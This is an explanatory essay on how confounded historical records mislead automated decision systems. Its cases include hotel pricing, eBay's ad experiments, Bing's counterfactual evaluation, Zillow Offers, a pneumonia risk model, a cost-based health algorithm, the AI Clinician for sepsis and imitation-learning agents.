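Hotel managers' habit of raising prices when demand is high can mislead a pricing agent for as long as the agent runs. Suppose a hotel with 150 rooms charges $80 on quiet nights and sells 60 rooms, and charges $120 on busy nights and sells 140. A pricing agent that fits a line through these records will find that each extra dollar goes with two more rooms sold, even if raising the price by a dollar on any given night actually reduces sales by three-quarters of a room.

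If the agent treats the correlation as cause and effect, it will charge $120 every night. On a quiet night it predicts 140 room sales but sells only 30, and revenue falls from $4,800 to $3,600.

A few bad nights may not correct the agent's mistake. Suppose that half of all nights are quiet and that the agent compares only prices and sales. At $120 the hotel now sells 30 rooms on quiet nights and 140 on busy ones, an average of 85. The records for $80 come only from quiet nights and still show 60. The higher price therefore still goes with higher sales, however long the agent continues. The agent has no reason to try $80 again, so it never sees a busy night at that price, which would reveal the mistake.

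Recording which nights are quiet helps only partly. Before the agent took over, every quiet night had the same price, so nobody could learn from those nights what a price change does. Managers also respond to things they do not write down, such as a rumour that a band is coming to town.

The agent could learn the true effect of price on sales cheaply by making small random changes. If it tossed a coin on quiet nights to choose between $76 and $84, it would sell about 63 rooms at the lower price and 57 at the higher one. The extra eight dollars would reduce sales by six rooms, or three-quarters of a room per dollar. In a real hotel, sales also vary for other reasons, so the agent would need many nights to see a difference this small.

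### Advertising to people who were coming anyway

When someone uses a search engine, advertisers bid automatically for a place beside the results and usually pay only if the person clicks. People often click on an ad for a shop they already meant to visit, so a bidding system that credits the ad with every purchase that follows a click can overstate the ad's effect.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports several large field experiments that tested how much eBay's search advertising was worth. In the simplest one, eBay stopped advertising on searches that contained its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but continued on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through unpaid search results, because people who had typed "eBay" clicked the unpaid link instead of the ad.

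Ads on other searches, such as those for a kind of guitar or shoe, could plausibly bring in people who had not thought of eBay. To measure their effect, eBay turned them off on Google for about two months in randomly selected regions covering about 30% of the 210 US media markets. It then compared sales there with sales in regions where the ads continued.

Blake and colleagues also calculated the return on advertising that eBay would have estimated without an experiment, by relating its ad spending to its sales across regions and days. The return here is the extra revenue minus the cost of the ads, as a percentage of that cost.

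| Method | Estimated return on advertising |
|---|---|
| Comparing spending with sales | Over 4,100% |
| The same comparison, adjusted for region and date | About 1,600% |
| Turning ads off in randomly chosen regions | −63% |

Each dollar of advertising brought in more than $42 by the first estimate, but about 37 cents by the experiment's estimate. The experiment's margin of error was wide, with returns ranging from −124% to −3%, but the entire range is a loss.

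The middle row shows that a more careful analysis of the same records can still be badly wrong. Adjusting for region and date removes the effects of large cities, which have more shoppers and more clicks, and of Christmas. This cut the estimate by more than half, but it still showed a huge profit where the experiment found a loss. The remaining error came from changes in shoppers' interest within each region. When people in one city want to buy more things, they search more, click more ads and buy more, so eBay's advertising bill and its sales rise together even if the ads have no effect.

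The average also masked differences between customers. The ads increased purchases by new and infrequent users, but frequent users, who accounted for most of the cost, bought about as much without them. A bidding agent that targeted the people most likely to buy after a click would therefore spend most on the group whose behaviour the ads barely changed.

Search ads may work better for lesser-known shops than they did for eBay, which was already famous. People are more likely to need an ad to find a shop they have never heard of. The experiments measured short-term sales, so they could have missed customers who discovered eBay through an ad and came back much later. A company may also have more reason to buy ads on searches for its own name if its rivals advertise there.

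### Answering "what if" questions with randomisation

The operators of an advertising system cannot run a two-month regional experiment for every setting they might want to change. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) describe an approach that needs fewer such experiments, which they tested on the system that places ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

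Bottou and colleagues begin with an example of how ordinary records mislead. In a sample of Bing result pages, people clicked the top ad 7.5% of the time when the second ad had a high quality score, and 6.2% of the time when it had a low one. Separating the pages by the quality of the top ad reversed the pattern. Where the top ad scored low, people clicked it 4.8% of the time beside a good second ad and 5.1% of the time beside a poor one. Where the top ad scored high, the figures were 15.6% and 18.1%. The original correlation made a better second ad appear to help the first because some searches, such as those by people ready to buy, attract good ads in both positions and also produce more clicks.

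Separating the pages in this way removes only the confounders that someone has thought of and recorded. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend adding a little randomness to the system's own decisions and keeping a record of the probability of each choice. For instance, the system has a threshold that determines whether an ad is good enough to appear above the search results. Instead of using one fixed threshold, it can multiply the threshold by a random number for each page. Operators can later reweight the recorded pages to estimate what would have happened under a different policy:

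estimated average = average of [outcome × (probability of the choice under the new policy ÷ its probability under the old one)]

Suppose a system randomly assigns a loose threshold to 90% of pages and a strict one to 10%. Out of 1,000 pages, the 900 with the loose threshold earn $90 in total, and the 100 with the strict one earn $12. To estimate what the system would have earned by using each threshold half the time, we weight the loose pages' earnings by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, which gives $50, and the strict pages' earnings by 0.5 ÷ 0.1, which gives $60. The estimate is $110, compared with the $102 the system actually earned, even though nobody has run the half-and-half policy.

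The threshold was set purely at random, so nobody had to list the confounders. Operators can also use a single set of records to answer many such questions, including ones they think of months later.

The formula fails if the old policy never used a particular threshold, because it would require dividing by a probability of zero. If the old policy used the threshold rarely, a few pages get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. The method therefore works best for modest changes to what the system already does. It also misses slower reactions. If Bing adopted a stricter threshold on every page, advertisers would eventually change their bids, and random variation between individual pages cannot reveal that effect. Bottou and colleagues treat those reactions separately.

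An operator can randomise more when it loses less from a bad choice. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) uses records from a system that fills banner ads with products after an automated bidder has bought the space. The operators of that system could randomise product placement aggressively without prohibitive losses. The paper notes that doing the same in web search leads to much larger losses.

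Automated campaign tools have since begun writing some ads as well as bidding. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that Meta trained to write ad text using the past performance of ads. Meta randomly gave nearly 35,000 advertisers either this model or an earlier one that imitated good ads. Over ten weeks, advertisers with the new model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate. Random assignment makes this much better evidence than comparing advertisers who chose the tool with those who did not. But the experiment measured clicks, and eBay's experience shows that paid ads can draw many clicks while producing few extra sales. To learn whether the new text sells more, an advertiser would need a holdout, a random group of people who see none of the ads.

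### Zillow's house purchases

The property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018. Its service, Zillow Offers, used an algorithm to estimate a house's value, made the owner a cash offer, carried out light renovations and resold the house. Zillow announced the end of the programme in November 2021, after very large losses. Many commentators have blamed the algorithm, but it could have failed in several ways.

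One possibility is a selection effect that would arise even with an algorithm that is right on average. Suppose its valuation errors average zero and have a standard deviation of $20,000, and suppose that each owner knows what the house is worth and sells only when the offer is too high. Half the offers are too low, and the owners refuse them. The company buys only the houses it has overvalued. For errors that follow the normal curve, the average error among those houses is

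σ × √(2/π) = $20,000 × 0.798 ≈ $16,000

The algorithm would show no bias when tested on all houses, yet the company would overpay by about $16,000 for each house it bought. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the owners choose which houses to sell, using knowledge that the algorithm lacks.

The finance professor Amit Seru made this argument, which economists call *adverse selection* or the lemons problem, about Zillow in an interview with Kiger (2021), in *Flip Flop*. An algorithm may lack data on a noisy street or neglected lawns next door, but the owner knows about them. Owners of unusually good houses therefore reject an average price, while owners of houses with hidden problems accept it. Seru and his colleagues had studied home-buying companies from 2013 to 2018, before Zillow's collapse, and found that most of them stuck to standard houses in areas where valuation was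 easy. Seru argues that errors on such houses would average out. This is true only to the extent that owners do not know about the errors, which is more plausible for a standard house with few hidden features. Zhang, Lu and Gui add in *iBuyer vs Agent* that these companies relied on information from the sellers themselves, because a quick offer leaves no time for a thorough inspection.

The business can still work despite selection, because some owners will accept less than their house is worth in return for a fast and certain sale. If every owner would give up $16,000 for this, and the company lowered all its offers by $16,000, half the owners would still accept and the company would pay about the right price on average. The discount would also have to cover renovation and selling costs, and a company that raised its offers to win more houses would be giving that discount away.

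Zillow (2021) gave a different account, blaming the difficulty of forecasting house prices and saying that limits on its capacity to resell houses had delayed some sales. It reported a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought houses in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032.

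On its earnings call, Zillow (2021) said the business depended on predicting prices three to six months ahead. It had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. Instead, its average margin fell from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. The chief executive, Rich Barton, stressed that the forecasts had been both too high and too low.

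Steady adverse selection doesn't easily explain that swing, because it would reduce the margin by a similar amount every quarter. An error that affects many houses at once, such as a forecast that missed a turn in the market, is a better explanation. But the two problems make each other worse. In the same simple model, if the algorithm overvalues every house by an extra $20,000, about 84% of owners accept and the average overpayment rises to nearly $26,000. If it undervalues every house by $20,000, only about 16% accept. The company buys about five times as many houses when its forecast is too high as when it is too low. Even if its forecasts were too high as often as too low, it would make most of its purchases when they were too high.

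Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* reports that Zillow's offers were too low to compete when prices rose quickly in early 2021. Zillow then changed its algorithm to bid more aggressively, and it bought too many houses just as the market began to soften. Analysts cited by Fortune (2022) thought Zillow had believed its own inflated numbers.

A third explanation is that people overrode the algorithm. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises claims by investors who are suing the company. They allege that Zillow, trying to catch up with competitors, let managers raise the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, after which purchases more than doubled in one quarter. They also allege that Zillow cut contractors' pay and gave them less work, so many turned down its jobs and unsold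 houses piled up. The order decided only that the investors could sue as a group. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review that decision, Zillow says the manual adjustments were meant to make the prices more accurate. Real Estate News (August 2026) described a dispute about investors' reliance on Zillow's public statements, but resolving it would not settle why the houses lost money.

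If the allegation is true, the increases could account for much of the loss without any selection effect. *Priced to Sell* (2021) found that the median asking price of Zillow's 250 listings in Phoenix in October 2021 was 6.2%, or $29,000, below what Zillow had paid. An increase of 7% would be more than enough to produce that gap. Overpaying in this way would also be a different kind of failure, because a manager who knowingly pays more than the estimate to grow faster has not been misled by a correlation. Better valuations would not have prevented it, but a limit on overrides might have.

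The size of the losses does not show what caused them either. Kiger puts the write-downs at about $30,000 per house, nearly twice the $16,000 in the simple model. Valuation errors with a standard deviation of about $38,000 would produce a $30,000 loss through selection alone, but so would many combinations of bad forecasts and deliberate increases. The write-downs also included the cost of selling the houses, not just overpayment. They were estimates, and Zillow (2022) later reported that the houses were selling faster, and on better terms, than it had projected.

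On the earnings call, Zillow also disclosed that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer went on to sell to it. People decline offers for many reasons, such as wanting only a free valuation or deciding not to move. If valuation errors alone decided who sold instead, the sellers would be the tenth with the most generous valuations, and with a standard deviation of $20,000, the average error among them would be about $35,000.

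In the business-school teaching case *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022) call adverse selection "one possible reason" for the failure. The public evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. A more decisive test would compare houses that Zillow bought with houses whose owners refused its offer and sold to someone else in the same month. If owners were accepting mainly the offers that were too high, the refused houses would have sold for more, relative to the algorithm's estimate, than the ones Zillow bought. If the forecast had missed a change in the market, both groups would have fallen short of their estimates by about the same amount. Zillow's announcement of the closure didn't include this comparison.

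## Hospital decisions learned from past treatment

Hospital records show what happened to patients after doctors treated them. If a dangerous condition is treated quickly and effectively, patients who have it may die less often than others, and a system trained on their records can learn that the condition is safe. Cost records have a related flaw, because they show no bill for patients who needed care but couldn't see a doctor.

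### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed hospital care. The models predicted each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong and reanalyses one of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died.

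The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. The researchers were also trying a less accurate method that produced simple rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors about this. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so these patients usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their risk fell below the average. Caruana (2017) adds in the talk *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

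Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they go straight to intensive care, and that 20% would die if they stayed at home. The model correctly predicts 5%, well below the average of 11%, so an agent that decides admissions by predicted risk sends them home. Out of 1,000 asthma patients, 200 now die instead of 50. The 5% is P(death | asthma) under the old admissions policy, but the decision depends on the probability of death if the hospital sends the patient home.

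Retraining on the new deaths would expose the mistake but might fix it only temporarily. The model would rate patients with asthma as high-risk, the agent would start admitting them again, and they would do well again. Later retraining on those good results could bring back the old rule.

The project could have removed the asthma rule from the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients. It rejected the networks anyway because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, Caruana and colleagues write that pregnant women may also get aggressive treatment for pneumonia, so a network might have sent them home. The project instead used logistic regression, a simpler method with one readable weight for each feature, although its AUC on one dataset was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the networks.

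Caruana and colleagues later showed that a readable model need not be less accurate. Theirs adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus a few from pairs of features:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, asthma) + …

Each f is a curve or a small map that a doctor can look at. On the 14,199 patients, this model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are popular but hard to interpret. It also learned the asthma rule, and it learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death, probably for similar reasons. Researchers on the original project had not noticed these last two patterns.

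A doctor can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or making it positive. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining is less reliable, because the model can learn part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing. The doctor has to guess how large a positive term should be, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without prompt care, and withholding care to create more such cases would be unethical. The repaired model may also score slightly worse on past records, since the asthma rule was true of them.

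Doctors' judgements can also enter the data through the tests they don't order. In this dataset, patients who had no blood urea test had a lower risk of death, presumably because doctors skip the test for people who look healthy. An agent that mistook this correlation for cause and effect would order fewer of these tests to try to reduce deaths.

A readable model only helps if someone recognises that a rule is wrong. The asthma rule was easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors believed. A spurious rule that agreed with medical opinion could have passed the same review unnoticed. Whether such a rule is a problem also depends on the model's intended use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), another talk, describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as a good one for health insurers, who only need to predict deaths under existing care.

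### Cost in place of medical need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm. Industry estimates suggest that algorithms of this kind are applied to about 200 million people a year. The study used records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, including the algorithm's scores.

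The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

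The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, costs averaged $1,801 a year less for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including difficulty with transport or time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

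They then trained three new algorithms on the same hospital's data, changing only the *label*, the outcome each algorithm learned to predict.

| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
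| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three are reasonable predictors of all the outcomes, but the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

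This was a proxy error, because the developers chose the wrong objective. They had the algorithm predict cost because cost correlates with need. It predicted cost accurately, so more data or a better model would not have closed the gap. But the correlation between cost and need depends on past treatment, since illness produces a bill only if the patient gets care. A low bill can therefore mean good health or poor access to a doctor, and in these records Black patients had poorer access. The correlation isn't spurious in the strict sense, since illness does raise spending. The mistake was to infer low need from low spending. Scores for detecting benefit fraud can have a similar flaw, because past findings of fraud depend on whom officials chose to investigate.

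Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients gain the most from the programme, which lets them treat a causal problem as a prediction problem. Changing the label did not test this assumption, and extra appointments may not help some very ill patients. Counting chronic conditions can also understate how sick a patient is, since a patient needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

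Doctors corrected little of the bias. For patients whose score was above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave the family doctor some background information and asked whether to enrol the patient. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each level of the score. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

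### The AI Clinician

The pneumonia and cost models only ranked patients, and hospitals decided what to do with the ranking. More ambitious systems learn which treatment to give. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns which action to take in each situation to get the most reward over time. The rule it learns is called a *policy*. The software usually learns by trial and error, but a hospital can't let it experiment on patients, so it has to learn from records of what doctors did.

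The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built to advise on sepsis, a severe infection in which organs start to fail (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with fluids through a vein and with *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

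The system learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. Its designers divided up to three days of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and set up the problem as follows:

- **States.** A clustering program sorted the patients' condition at each step into 750 groups, using 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
- **Actions.** There were five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors, which makes 25 combinations.
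- **Reward.** A patient who survived earned +100 at the end of the record, and one who died earned −100. Each step of delay reduced the value of this by 1%.

The designers counted how often patients in state s who received treatment a moved to each other state s′. These shares are T(s′ | s, a). The value Q of a treatment is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × the value of the best treatment in s′]

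where the sum runs over all possible next states and R is the reward on reaching one. The program starts with an arbitrary policy and improves it until it can't find a better treatment for any state.

The difference between observing and setting a variable matters here too. T records what happened to patients whom doctors chose to give a treatment, but the formula uses it to predict what would happen if the system gave that treatment to everyone in the state. The two are the same only if the 750 states capture everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's chances. A doctor may also respond to things the states leave out, such as grey skin, confusion or a remark from the surgeon. The designers addressed one such influence by excluding patients whose doctors appeared to have stopped treatment because they considered it futile.

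Komorowski and colleagues tested the finished policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Under the policy, patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. On the scale from −100 to +100, the doctors' decisions had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's 84.5. Patients whose doses came closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

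The trade-press article *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* reported that the system matched or beat human decisions 98% of the time. Patient records cannot show this directly, because each patient received only one course of treatment and nobody knows how they would have fared under another.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

The 84.5 comes from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a policy would do from records made under a different one. The basic method is the reweighting that Bottou and colleagues used for Bing's ads, but a patient's treatment is a sequence of decisions, so the weights multiply:

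weight of a record = product, over all steps, of (probability of the action under the new policy ÷ its probability under the doctors' policy)

Suppose the new policy always prescribes one treatment in each state, and doctors chose that treatment with probability 0.2 at each of ten steps. A record that matches the policy at every step gets a weight of (1 ÷ 0.2)¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, and every other record gets zero. On average, only one patient in 9.8 million would match, so a hospital with 17,000 patients would probably have none.

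That probability is realistic. In the test hospitals, patients received close to the recommended dose of vasopressors 58% of the time and of fluids 36% of the time. If these matches were independent, both would occur together about 21% of the time. The records at the Boston hospital also averaged about 14 steps rather than ten.

Even if doctors chose the policy's recommended treatment half the time, only one patient in 1,024 would match the policy at all ten steps. The AI Clinician's first test set had 3,417 patients, so about three would match. A single death among those three would raise the policy's apparent death rate from zero to a third.

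The designers used two techniques to make the estimate more stable, though neither adds any patients who received the recommended care. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total of the weights, which prevents one very large weight from producing an absurd estimate. The designers also treated the policy as following its own recommendation only 99% of the time, so that a record with a few mismatches would keep some weight. But if the other 24 treatments share the remaining 1% equally, and doctors were as likely to choose one treatment as another, a single mismatch still reduces a record's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

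The reported estimates are consistent with a few patients having determined the result. Because of the 1% reduction for each step after the first, a survivor with an average record of 14 steps scores 100 × 0.99¹³, or 87.8. If every record had that length, the doctors' 56.9 would correspond to a death rate of about 18%, close to the 16.4% who died in the test hospitals, and the AI Clinician's 84.5 would correspond to about 2%. The AI Clinician paper did not claim anything like this, and said only that even a small reduction in deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of whether clinicians accept the system's advice, cites a less extreme but still very large possible fall in mortality, from around 13% to around 5%.

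The spread of the estimates also suggests that one or two survivors carried nearly all the weight in many of the redraws. Komorowski and colleagues redrew their test patients at random 2,000 times and recalculated the score each time, and the middle half of the results lay between 84.3 and 87.7. A single survivor with a record of 18 steps, the longest possible, would score almost exactly 84.3, and one with 14 steps would score almost exactly 87.7, although this match could be a coincidence.

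Omer Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's authors, published guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare in January 2019. They asked researchers to check whether the system had access to everything that influenced the doctors, and how many patients effectively remain after the analysis discards those whose treatment differed from the policy. A common measure of that number is the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the patients' weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If three patients have equal, nonzero weights and thousands have a weight of zero, the effective sample size is three.

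### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made a sharper criticism in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that in the AI Clinician's own results, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors, which the system's designers had included for comparison, usually scored higher than the doctors. Few people believe that intensive-care units should stop treating sepsis, so the finding casts doubt on the scoring method.

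In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug score effectively comes from patients who received no drugs, and these patients were the healthiest. They denied that the AI Clinician's score had the same bias. If it did, they argued, the system would mostly have recommended no drugs, but it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did.

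That argument shows that the system did not simply copy the treatment of the healthiest patients, but it doesn't make the score reliable. Reweighting is supposed to correct for this kind of imbalance. Very sick patients who got no drugs are rare, so their records should get very large weights and pull the no-drug score down. Since this did not happen, either there were too few such patients or the recorded states did not show how ill people were. Either problem would also affect the AI Clinician's score, though not necessarily by as much.

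Komorowski and colleagues had better answers to some of the other criticisms. Jeter and colleagues had built their own model from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, so their results could not show whether the original was reproducible. They had also presented the doses their model suggested for one patient whose blood pressure stayed very low for more than ten hours. Komorowski and colleagues replied that one unusual patient proves nothing, particularly with a different model. They accepted that four-hour steps were coarse for patients whose condition can change in minutes, and described the choice as a compromise with the available data.

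Two pieces of evidence in the reply are weaker than they appear. The reply reports a simulation of 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, which gave a death rate of 22.47%, almost identical to the real 22.5%. This only tests whether the model reproduces what happened when doctors made the decisions, and a model that had absorbed every confounder in the records would pass just as easily. The reply also cites, as a sign of safety, that more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had done so. At 5%, each step where the doctor's treatment matches the recommended one multiplies the record's weight by 20.

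The link between following the advice and surviving is also hard to interpret. Doctors tend to give unusually large doses to patients who are getting worse, so deaths would be more common far from the recommended dose even if the recommended doses were merely typical. The reply also concedes that the original comparison averaged each patient's difference from the recommended dose over time, so someone who got a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little counted as having followed the advice perfectly.

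Randomised trials offer some independent evidence on the general advice to give less fluid and start vasopressors earlier. Komorowski and colleagues cited a small trial in which restricting fluids looked beneficial, and another in which early vasopressors helped control shock. A larger US trial, CLOVERS, later randomly assigned 1,563 patients to that general approach or to more fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home, a difference that chance could easily explain. This makes a very large benefit from the AI Clinician less plausible, but doesn't refute the system, because its advice varies from patient to patient.

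The researchers called the system a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and they acknowledged that it might have learned some wrong decisions.

### Penalising rare treatments

The optimizer's curse is especially severe for treatments that doctors rarely used. If four patients received an unusual dose and all survived, the dose looks perfect. With thousands of combinations of patient state and treatment, many such flukes will occur.

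*Pessimistic* methods deal with this by lowering the estimated value of a treatment when there is little data on it. A simple version is

cautious value = estimated value − β ÷ √n

where n is the number of times doctors used the treatment in that state and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 100, the dose that four patients survived falls from 100 to 50. A common dose with an estimated value of 70, based on 400 patients, falls only to 65, so the system prefers it. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method from 2020, works in a similar spirit by pushing down the value of actions that are uncommon in the data. The AI Clinician used a cruder safeguard, ignoring any transition that occurred fewer than five times.

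These methods reduce errors from having too few patients, but they do not remove confounding, which can be just as strong for the most common treatments. In an invented example, 2,000 sepsis patients have identical records, but half look much worse to the doctor at the bedside. A drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter in both groups, and doctors give it mostly to the patients who look worse.

| How the patient looks (not recorded) | Drug? | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
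|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes | 200 | 15 | 7.5% |
| Better | No | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Worse | Yes | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| Worse | No | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | Yes | 1,000 | 255 | 25.5% |
| All | No | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |

The system has only the last two rows, so the drug appears to kill people. The bias ran the other way with the hospital dressing, which went to patients who were already safe. A pessimistic system might add two standard errors to each death rate, giving 28.3% with the drug and 18.3% without. The ranking stays the same because each option has 1,000 patients, which makes the two penalties nearly equal. The system withholds the drug from everyone, and 500 of the next 2,000 such patients die, compared with 415 under the doctors' existing practice and 375 if everyone had received the drug.

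With more data, the penalties would shrink but the false gap would stay at about 9.5 percentage points. Pessimism keeps a system closer to ordinary medical practice, which rules out some of the strangest recommendations. But here both options are ordinary practice, and the error comes from not knowing why doctors chose one or the other.

Recording how patients look would solve the problem in this example, but not in a real hospital, where there are many such details. Without a randomised trial, analysts can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to reverse a recommendation, and distrust any recommendation that a weak factor could reverse.

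### Sepsis systems in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the medical journal *JAMA* published a study of when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor that doctors often add when a first one is not enough. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, explains the case for using reinforcement learning. Trials of such drugs have often found no average benefit, but many patients in them may have received the drugs at the wrong time, and a policy tailored to the individual might do better.

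According to HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*, the researchers trained the system on more than 3,500 patients and tested it on records from nearly 11,000 others. It often recommended starting vasopressin earlier than doctors had, and patients whose treatment matched its advice were less likely to die in hospital. Patients who started even earlier than it recommended did worse, which HospiMedica presents as a sign that each patient has a narrow window for starting the drug. That may be true, but doctors might also start vasopressin very early when a patient is deteriorating fast, which would produce the same pattern even if the timing made no difference. Evaluating a single decision, when to start one drug, is easier than evaluating the AI Clinician, which had 25 options every four hours, but it still doesn't account for signs that doctors saw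 and did not record.

Trials are the obvious next step, but they are expensive when the likely benefit is small. A simple trial would need about 5,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 16% to 14%. By contrast, a developer can evaluate a policy on 79,000 old records without recruiting anyone.

In *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's designers, observed how physicians responded to unsafe AI recommendations in a realistic simulation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) examines less direct effects of such advice. A doctor at the bedside can see grey skin, which the software can't detect, and this is a good reason to let these systems advise rather than act. The safeguard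 works only if the doctor overrules the software when what they see warrants it, and the doctors who reviewed the cost-based scores rarely changed the outcome.

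## How trained agents learn to act on irrelevant cues

The AI Clinician estimated the value of each treatment before choosing one. In many other agents, a neural network maps observations directly to actions. The network learns from examples or rewards that don't identify which parts of its input matter. If an irrelevant *cue*, such as a tag or a product's position on a page, happens to accompany the right action during training, the network may learn to act on it.

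### Copying an expert

Developers can train an agent by having it imitate an expert. They record what the expert saw and did at each moment, and a network learns to predict the action from the observation. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Only one network's input includes the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes.

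Braking usually lasts for several video frames, so a lit brake light on the dashboard in one frame is an excellent predictor of braking in the next. A network that sees the dashboard in its training video learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A network that sees only the view through the windscreen has to learn from that view, and it drives well.

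*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that the hazard on the road is the confounder. The hazard makes the driver brake, which turns on the brake light, and it also makes the driver keep braking. Switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

A purchasing agent trained to imitate a hospital's buyer could go wrong in the same way. During an outbreak, the buyer orders extra gloves for several weeks in a row, so last week's order predicts this week's well. An agent that learned only to repeat last week's order would miss the start of an outbreak. If it placed a large order for some other reason, it would keep placing large orders.

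The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also tested the idea in video games and simulated control tasks. They trained pairs of networks on the same demonstrations, but also gave one network in each pair the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small symbol on the screen. These networks needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the symbol predicted the expert's moves better in recordings not used in training, but scored lower when it played.

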